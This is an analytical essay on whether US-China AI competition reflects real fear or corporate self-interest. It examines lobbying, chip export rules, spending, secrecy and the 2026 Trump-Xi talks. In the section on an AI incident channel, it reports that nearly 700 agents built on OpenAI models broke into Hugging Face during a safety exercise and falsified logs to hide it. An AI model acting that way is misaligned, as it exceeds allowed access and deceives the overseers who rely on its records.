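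She identifies different groups around each president. Under Biden, they included Eric Schmidt and the think tank he backed after chairing the National Security Commission, as well as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Under Trump, they were mainly investors and companies connected to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells data software to the military.

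In another paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence so that it can dominate the world. Chinese leaders do speak of technological competition, but that does not amount to a race for superintelligence. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. If so, these companies have a good reason to emphasize competition with China, because Congress is unlikely to spend public money to help one American company beat another.

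Liu discloses a conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where she is a resident journalist. The same foundation funded CSET and RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Hashim, her co-author on the study, edits Transformer. Liu names and criticises all these organisations, which is somewhat reassuring. But she mostly describes the Biden-era group in terms of their ideas and the Trump-era group in terms of their investments. That may be accurate, but it is also more flattering to the people her publisher's funder supported.

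### Facebook and the defence contractors

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Liu calls a publicity stunt to court the Chinese government. The change fitted his company's interests, since it wanted Beijing's goodwill in 2016 and the Senate's in 2018. But China had published its plan to lead the world in AI in the meantime, so he also had a new reason to worry.

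Defence companies used the argument to ask for money rather than to avoid rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

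The order of events only partly fits this account. Wang testified in July 2023, so his testimony cannot have won a deal made the year before. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, made the argument as a customer to suppliers, citing China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

### A Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project"

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the New Yorker and discussed the investigation on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to the summary in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials, from 2017 on, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." One official who looked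 into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, according to Kanchwala (2026).

This evidence is limited because The New Yorker published the officials' account some nine years after the first meetings, and the "sales pitch" verdict is one official's opinion of Altman's motives. Altman could also have heard a garbled version of something real, since China's plan of July 2017 did mention mathematical theory for AGI. But supporting theoretical research is much less than a crash programme, and if Altman had feared such a programme, he would have had every reason to help the officials confirm it.

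The episode also shows where Snyder's theory may fail for AI. In his theory, interest groups succeed because nobody else can check their claims. Here the officials had better access to secrets about China than the company did. They asked for a source and looked into the claim, and at least one was not persuaded.

### SB 1047 and the AI Action Plan

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose it because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had already written that Chinese dominance was "the single greatest risk of AI".

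The bill's opponents got what they wanted when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. But the reason he gave was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky. The campaign is therefore evidence of what its backers thought would persuade Californians, but not that fear of China decided the outcome.

OpenAI used the argument more broadly in 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. The company's submission mentions China more than 30 times and, by Liu's count, cites it in support of every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and fewer copyright restrictions on its training material.

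All three requests would have been worth money to OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. China therefore looks more like a justification for the requests than a motive, though it may have affected how much the company asked for. The requests could still be good policy. If Chinese companies train on any book they can find while American companies have to pay, the American companies are at a disadvantage regardless of OpenAI's motives.

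The plan released in July called for faster building and more government purchasing. OpenAI had asked for both, but so had others. The administration had revoked Biden's order on AI on its first day in office, so it can't have needed much persuading.

### Did the companies persuade the politicians?

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, comes closest to showing how the race argument passed from companies to senators. Company witnesses connected the unrestricted development of AI with American values, and several senators then made the same connection. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to copy China's regulations, which he thought would harm the public. Opponents of regulation could thus present China both as a rival that would benefit if the United States regulated AI and as an example of a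 country with too much regulation.

A senator who repeats a witness's point may already have believed it, since committees choose their witnesses and a senator may invite a chief executive because he expects to agree with him. When Altman testified again in May 2025, the leading Republican and the leading Democrat at the hearing both talked about beating China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Altman only had to add his request for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Samm Sacks told Transformer that this technique is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But it works only because officials already worry about China, so its success is also evidence that the worry did not depend on lobbyists.

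Researchers disagree about who did the most to promote the race argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says that industry and national security figures turned it from an occasional talking point into an established position, which they use to oppose competition and privacy rules. He and Heeks put more weight on state actors and pundits.

The 2022 chip controls are the hardest case to explain by profit. Liu cites a WIRED report that traces them to a few people who had worked at CSET and the White House science office, among them Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China analyst Paul Triolo, partly credits "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it needs. None of these people stood to sell more if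 China lost access to advanced chips. They did gain influence and important jobs, but Snyder's theory fits them less well than it fits a steelmaker who wants battleships.

Even if a company plants a fear, the official who acts on it may be sincere. If an executive seeking profit frightens a senator into voting for a subsidy, the senator's own motive is still fear. To attribute the policy to domestic interests, a researcher would have to show that the senator would not have been afraid without the executive. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's most senior officials came back to China. This suggests that the fear was widespread inside the government, but it does not show where the fear came from.

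### The change of government in 2025

Trump's return looks like a good test of whether policy follows the governing coalition's interests. His officials kept Biden's language about the race but drew a different conclusion. Biden's officials had mainly wanted to deny China advanced chips, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The new officials also had different connections. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI; Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI.

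The new coalition's effect on policy is hard to isolate because DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, but Trump revoked it the same day R1 was released, so Sacks's claim is better evidence of how officials defended the decision than of why they made it. Later decisions, such as those on chip exports, could reflect the new coalition's influence, the response to R1, or both.

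The new officials also held different beliefs about AI. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes this has less reason to think that a few months' lead could decide everything, and more reason to care about market share. Krishnan's beliefs and his former firm's interests support the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy which of them mattered.

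Political donations show who wanted access, but they are only a rough guide to who got their way. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, together about 2.5 per cent of the $239 million it raised. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund devoted to AI. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If those candidates win and vote as its backers hope, researchers will again have to ask whether the money changed their minds or went to people who already agreed.

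### Believers who profit

Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays about the race in 2024 and soon afterwards started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. These investments alone don't show that he promoted the race to make money from it, because somebody who sincerely expected AI to transform the world would also invest in chips and power stations.

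People's business interests can shape their beliefs, but their beliefs can also lead them to choose a business. If half of all software founders thought China was a serious military threat, and those founders were three times as likely as the others to start a defence company, three-quarters of defence founders would hold that view. All of them would profit from saying so, and an observer who took the profit as proof of insincerity would be wrong about most defence founders.

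Still, if an executive benefits from a Chinese threat and would describe one whether or not it existed, his description is poor evidence that the threat is real. But his interest doesn't show that it is false, so the sensible response is to look for other evidence, as the intelligence officials did in 2017.

A comparison between companies shows more than the record of any one of them, because they all start from the same premise, that the United States must stay ahead of China:

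| Company | What it concluded | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | The military should spend more on AI | Contracts |
| Meta | The government should not restrict American innovation | Lower costs and fewer obligations |
| OpenAI, in 2025 | Data centres, government use and access to training data should expand | Cheaper inputs and a large customer |
| Nvidia | America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" | Chinese customers |
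| Anthropic | The government should tighten chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |

Each company's conclusion suits its business, even where two companies' conclusions contradict each other. That is hard to explain if the companies reasoned only from the danger, which suggests that their interests influenced the policies they recommended. It doesn't show whether they believed the premise.

### Anthropic's case for a lead

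Anthropic set out its own reasons in May 2026 in *2028*, which argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for its use. Dictatorships have so far needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, the company says, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It also considers the military danger immediate, because a government can start using a model's new abilities within weeks. If a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, the company says the Communist Party would have had first access to it.

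Anthropic argues that chips are China's main weakness. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, the company thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It avoids calling the competition a race because it sees no finish line, and it supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety.

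Anthropic's request for chip controls is weak evidence of sincerity, even though companies usually want fewer rules. The controls would reduce Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic would face weaker competitors and perhaps less competition for chips. A company would therefore make this request whether it fully believed the paper or only wanted to protect its market.

Anthropic judges Chinese statements about the controls partly by the interests of the people making them. It treats Chinese executives' complaints about the chip shortage as confirmation that the controls work, but says that the officials and state media who call the controls futile are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". That may be right, but the executives want chips, so they also have a reason to describe the shortage as severe. An equally suspicious reader could discount Anthropic's paper because of Anthropic's own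 interests.

The requests for a slowdown in September 2026 fit the profit explanation less well. Slower development would delay the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and the requests gave politicians who wanted regulation an argument from inside the industry. OpenAI had also reversed its position, since sixteen months earlier Altman had asked for rules that would not slow the company down. If China had merely been an excuse for speed, OpenAI gave up that excuse while it could still have used it. Not every company joined in. In August, according to Rendall and colleagues, Zuckerberg was still writing about the importance of actions that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

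But a slowdown harms a leading company less if its competitors have to slow down too. Amodei wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chips, so Anthropic would have kept its position against Chinese companies while it took more care. This is consistent with Anthropic's warning in May that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument for having a lead. The consistency is evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though a company that wanted to preserve its advantage could have made the same two proposals in the same order.

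The argument has a practical weakness, whatever the motive behind it. American models were already about six months ahead when Speaker Johnson said that hasty safeguards would lose the race. Anthropic could reply that six months is too small a lead and that a longer one would make safeguards politically easier. But it would need a reason to think that politicians who will not use a six-month lead for safety would use a two-year lead that way.

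## What governments do: spending, chip controls, secrecy and talks

Regardless of who first convinced officials in Washington that they were in a race, those officials then had to approve budgets, license chips, guard secrets and negotiate with Beijing. These actions can rule out motives that a speech leaves open, but only if the government itself chose them. This seriously limits what they can show about motives in AI, because companies do most of the building.

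### Who pays for the computing

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Early in 2026 their forecasts for the year totaled well over $600 billion. In mid-2025 Bank of America analysts estimated that China's capital spending on AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan ($84 to 98 billion) that year, with up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) coming from government and about $24 billion from the large internet companies. Chinese figures for 2026 are less complete, but ByteDance alone reportedly planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion).

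On these numbers, the American companies outspent all of China roughly four to one in 2025, and most of the Chinese money was public. The comparison is rough because Amazon's total includes warehouses, and because an American tax law of July 2025 gives companies indirect public support by letting them deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. In its most conspicuous direct investment that year, the US government spent $8.9 billion on about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, not on computers for AI.

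Private spending on this scale is weak evidence of the American government's motives, since Amazon would build data centres even without China if customers paid for them. The government's own actions on data centres are more informative. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters from both parties showed that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Trump promised to keep pushing for them anyway, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. His promise is evidence against electoral survival as his motive and is consistent with either economic growth or the race with China.

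At the same briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. A government worried only about China's progress would have little reason to object to an American data centre in Norway, and one that wanted the world to run on American technology would need many data centres abroad. Trump may think that foreign sites are easier to attack or steal from, but a wish for investment at home is a simpler explanation.

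Because so much of China's spending is public, Beijing could more easily concentrate computing power in a single national project. The best evidence on whether it has done so is a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed is genuine. According to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. Huawei could make roughly 750,000 that year for all Chinese AI companies, so he wanted about 27 per cent of the supply and got about 2 per cent. Liang had a reason to blame slow progress on a shortage, and it is unclear whether officials or Huawei decided how many chips he got.

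Imported chips, which officials do allocate, show the same pattern. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, approves each purchase of Nvidia's H200. It let ByteDance and Tencent import roughly 10,000 each, and a few others are expected to get similar amounts. A government in a hurry to build AGI first would more likely have given most of the chips to its best laboratory. By spreading them among competitors, Beijing looks more like a government that wants a broad industry and would rather not pick a winner.

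### Is it an arms race by Scharre's test?

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in 2021 that the competition over AI was not an arms race. He wrote that military spending grows abnormally fast in an arms race, but AI took up only a tiny part of military budgets. He still worried that armed forces afraid of falling behind would deploy AI systems before testing them properly.

The Pentagon's AI request grew by an average of 31 per cent a year, from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. Spending on any new technology grows quickly at first because it starts near zero. The 2024 figure was about 0.2 per cent of the $842 billion that the Pentagon asked for that year. The 2026 request gave autonomous systems their own section, worth $13.4 billion. That is about seven times the 2024 AI figure, but most of it pays for drones and other vehicles,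 which the 2024 figure mostly left out. The $13.4 billion was little more than 1 per cent of the total 2026 request for national defence.

China does not publish what its army spends on AI. Its official defence budget rose by a little over 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, faster than its economy grew but not fast enough to suggest a crash programme. Foreign estimates of its real military spending are higher. In January 2026 Trump called for an American defence budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. If Congress approved that, total American military spending would probably meet Scharre's test, though this would not show that AI was the reason.

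By Scharre's measure, then, military AI is not an arms race so far. But the measure was designed for weapons that governments bought, such as the battleships built before 1914. The four American technology companies spent more than 200 times as much in 2025 as the Pentagon had requested for AI in 2024, and an army can later license or requisition what they build. The measure could therefore miss a real arms race in AI. But counting private spending would make a boom in commercial chatbots look like a military build-up.

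### Selling chips and withholding them

The Trump administration has changed its mind several times about selling AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay within the limits set by Biden's officials. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which performs roughly six times as well as the H20, for a 25 per cent fee, as JD Supra describes.

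The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the sales could not reduce supply in the United States, buyers had to screen their own customers, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first.

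Both supporters and opponents of the sales said they wanted to beat China. Jake Sullivan, who had restricted chips under Biden, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* attributes the disagreement to different expectations about AI. If superintelligence is near, computing power may decide who gets it, and each chip sold to China shortens the American lead. If it is not near, strict controls may fail to hold China back while they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Brookings favoured the second view because it thought progress had reached a plateau. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for slower development, so they evidently saw no plateau. That weakens the case for selling, even on Brookings' own reasoning.

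Two officials who both fear China can disagree about whether it is more dangerous with American chips or with a chip industry of its own, so the contradiction between the two policies is not enough to show that China was a pretext. But each theory also implies how the government should sell the chips.

The 25 per cent charge on H200 sales to China makes most sense as a way to raise money. Trump gave a reason of that kind when he said the sales would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, the government should want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible at low prices, but the charge makes Huawei's chips more competitive. If the aim is to protect a lead in frontier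 AI, the government should not allow H200 sales to China at all.

The motive for the testing requirement is similarly unclear. Officials presented it as a check on the chips' performance and security. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip made in Taiwan that passes through a laboratory in the United States becomes an import, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on it. Either security or revenue could have been the reason for the rule, so one cannot tell from the rule which the officials cared about more.

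Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave two defenses of the policy that are hard to reconcile. In January he said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In July he told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By the first argument, minimal exports are a disappointment, and they are good news only to someone who thinks the chips are dangerous, as many members of Congress did. He may just have been answering their question. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler had been pressing his staff to approve sales faster. If they are right, his private conduct matched the January argument better than the July one.

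Trump seems to hold neither theory firmly. In November 2026 he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none but, according to KJZZ, added that China would then make its own. CNA reports that he also suggested Nvidia might sell China Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

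### The November rule

By contrast, the Commerce Department's remote-access rule of 16 November tightened controls. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so fewer than 800 of them reach the limit. Linked sites count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting its computers among several buildings.

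The stated purpose was to stop foreign actors from using American technology to threaten national security and foreign policy interests. One exemption supports that claim. Chinese companies may still rent computing power for systems that only recommend products, videos or other commercial content. These systems earn ByteDance and Alibaba a lot of money but have little military use. A government that mainly wanted to damage China's economy, or to win every part of the AI market, would have had no reason to exempt them.

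Other features suit American business. The rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts certain buyers with American connections. Officials could reasonably trust these buyers more, and the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, although it appeared in Commerce's name. Commerce, under Lutnick, had favoured selling chips and came under pressure after the Nvidia scandal. This change in who wrote the rules explains the timing of the tougher policy much better than China's conduct does, since China had been renting chips abroad for years and did nothing new that week. The officials behind each policy may have sincerely wanted to beat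 China, but that wish did not determine whether the government sold chips or withheld them.

### Why Beijing turned chips away

China has been reluctant to buy American AI chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip's alleged "backdoors", hidden features that might let outsiders track or disable it. State media called the chip unsafe and outdated, and the government barred foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding. After Washington approved the H200, China's planning agency left orders unanswered for about eight months. David Sacks, who had defended sales as a way to spread American technology, said China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

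When the agency did act, it let in very few chips. American licences let each company buy up to about 100,000 H200s, Tom's Hardware reports, but the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent on the mainland were about a tenth of that. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping to China. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

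Beijing kept the chips out of state-funded data centres but let private companies have some. It may have feared backdoors or wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei. It may also have wanted Chinese companies to learn to manage without Nvidia in case Washington cut off supplies again, since Washington had already stopped and restarted H20 sales within four months. These motives all point to a long contest, and Beijing accepted serious difficulties for Chinese developers in acting on them. Tom's Hardware says that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's.

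The refusal is close to a costly signal, although Beijing probably did not intend it as one. Observers can infer from it how soon Beijing expects AI to matter decisively, but not whether China is fearful or ambitious, since a patient state can be either.

Until November, however, the refusal did less harm than it seemed to, because Chinese companies could use the same chips abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented share of China's computing power to rise from nearly a quarter to 31 per cent by the end of 2027. Most of the rented computers are in Southeast Asia. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures when the new rule threatened this supply. It seems likely that Beijing wanted to use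 American computing power without depending on it, because a government indifferent to that power would have had less to complain about. Still, the ministry might have objected to any rule aimed at Chinese companies.

The chips in Hong Kong now offer a cleaner test of whether Beijing is in a hurry. They are nearly as numerous as Huawei's reported output for the year, and better suited to training. If the American rule works and Beijing still keeps them out, it will be giving up a large amount of computing power with no easy substitute, and that will greatly strengthen the case that it is not in a hurry. If it lets them in, its earlier refusal will seem to have been possible only because rented chips were available. The figure of 600,000 needs some caution, though. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of such products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about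 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each.

### Who keeps secrets

In 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the best-known names in the field had disappeared from the journals, concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. After the war an American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone outside the government.

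Nothing comparable has happened in AI. DeepSeek published the *weights* of R1, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, along with a paper on how it was trained. Xi endorsed the practice in July 2026, when he stressed the importance of "encouraging open-source, openness, collaboration and sharing", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). A government that expected its leading laboratory to produce a decisive strategic advantage would be foolish to let it publish methods that the United States could use.

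But a follower gives up less by being open than a leader does. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a model slightly behind the best American ones gives its rivals little they don't already have, while it gains users abroad and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Alibaba has published many models, but in 2025 it kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max to itself, which is ordinary for a company that sells access to its models. If a Chinese laboratory overtook the Americans and still published its best model, that would be much stronger evidence against a race for dominance.

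The Chinese government guards AI researchers more closely than AI models. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. One obvious reason is that researchers know what their laboratory will try next, which outsiders can't learn from a published model. But officials may also have wanted to stop American companies from hiring them, or feared that the United States would have them detained, as when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. The travel limits therefore don't show that China has a secret project, because a government short of talent would have reason to impose them without one.

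American secrecy about AI is mostly commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, but they sell access to them and employ many researchers from abroad, including from China. In January 2025 Biden's officials imposed an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which the rule of November 2026 removed. The removal matters less than it seems, because companies have their own reasons to protect weights and licensing rules don't stop theft. Still, it appears at odds with the administration's fear of Chinese copying.

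Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up" with China, because a country in the lead does not share. CBS News quotes his estimate of the lead as "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He could want to keep that lead out of fear, pride or commercial interest. But he has not ordered the laboratories to stop publishing, have the security services vet their staff or move to guarded sites. An American government that believed it was one breakthrough away from dominating the world, or from being dominated, would probably have taken some of these steps by now.

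### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The May meeting in Beijing led to a Board of Trade, and the first two meetings between them produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments' accounts of the later meetings overlap only partly:

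| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, and agreement on that term | A channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI (Trump), and a person involved in any major military operation (Bessent) | Better communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, with AI always under human control |

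The Lima statement required little of either country. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, nobody could verify compliance, and a government driven by ambition gave up no more by signing than one driven by fear. The statement may still have been useful, because officers on each side can cite it to oppose a colleague who proposes more automation.

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen agreement is broader and vaguer. An officer who approves each of a machine's recommendations within seconds would satisfy his wording. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The Straits Times reports that Bessent also told CNBC the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the agreement is very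 little help in explaining why the two countries compete.

The "joint guardrails" are harder to assess because Trump announced them during a press briefing and gave no details. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official news agency's account, reports that Xi asked for coordination but does not use Trump's phrase. Xi's position had hardly changed. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he called in July for AI to stay under human control and repeated the call at the White House in September, while Trump resisted restrictions.

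Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", but two months later he worried aloud that the technology "may be too super". China had done nothing in between that would explain the change. At home, a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party had just lost both chambers of Congress. Either fear of accidents or the need for a diplomatic success could explain his new tone, even if he trusted China no more than before.

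The channel for AI incidents could become more informative than any of these statements. A serious incident had already happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how bad an incident must be before one warns the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted just before the Shenzhen meeting that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

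Setting up the channel carries almost no risk, but using it could be damaging. A government that reported an escaped AI system would admit a failure and reveal something about what its laboratories can build. A state bent on dominance would try to hide both, while a state that mainly feared a crisis would have more reason to accept the embarrassment. A prompt warning about an incident that the other country had not yet noticed would therefore reveal more about motives than all three summits, though a warning about something already in the newspapers would reveal very little.

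The chip rule was the riskiest act around the Shenzhen meeting. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump sat down with Xi, and the officials beside Trump, Bessent and Marco Rubio, ran agencies that had helped to draft it, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* points out. Trump was risking a trade truce that runs only until January 2027. China could easily retaliate by letting its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month. The rule showed that the administration would risk retaliation to limit China's computing power, but either a frightened government or a dominant one might think that risk worth taking.

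Xi responded to the rule with an embrace at the airport and a request to manage disagreements. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China badly needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was its best hope of doing so. A country in that position has good reason to show restraint whatever its ultimate aims, and it can stop as soon as the truce ends. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December.

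## What intelligence can establish about a rival's AI

When Trump and Xi meet in Miami, each will depend on his own intelligence agencies to tell him how good the other country's AI is and what the other government intends to do with it. The published evidence, most of it American, is much better on capabilities than on intentions.

### What analysts can see

Hardware is the easiest part of an AI programme to observe. Satellites can photograph data centres, and the chip trade leaves traces in orders and company accounts. In April, Kyle Chan (2026) of Brookings used public sources to give a House committee a detailed picture of China's AI chip supply. Chinese-made chips had 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, in addition to Huawei's total of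 about 750,000.

These figures leave out smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, which Chan thinks have helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the Americans. Physical projects can also stay hidden for a while. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the lithography machine that the most advanced chips require. Chan calls China's drive for its own chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". China therefore does have a crash programme, but for chips, and Chan says that American export controls greatly accelerated it.

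Released models are also easy to assess. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, American testers can run the model on their own computers, so the developer cannot give them a special version to test.

Analysts know far less about a laboratory's unreleased models and training methods, and about leaders' plans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, listed two kinds of source for its full report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai: its own tests and the company's published scores (CAISI, 2026). Neither could reveal what Z.ai was training next.

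### The American threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) stated that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. U.S. intelligence agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of at least 95 per cent. A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) dropped the qualifier and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

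The judgements of capability are more specific, especially in 2025, when the agencies thought Chinese companies already led the world in image recognition and surveillance technology but would struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers without the best lithography machines. In 2026 they called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. Their passages on AI don't estimate how many months China is behind, and they don't mention AGI or a secret programme to build it.

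The agencies cite no evidence for the 2030 aim. The same date appears in the State Council's public 2017 plan to make China the main centre of AI innovation. The agencies' word "displace" is a fair inference, since there can be only one main centre, but it doesn't explain why China wants that position. A government could have set the same goal out of fear, ambition or a desire for growth. The agencies may have better evidence in their classified reports, but nothing in the public text indicates this.

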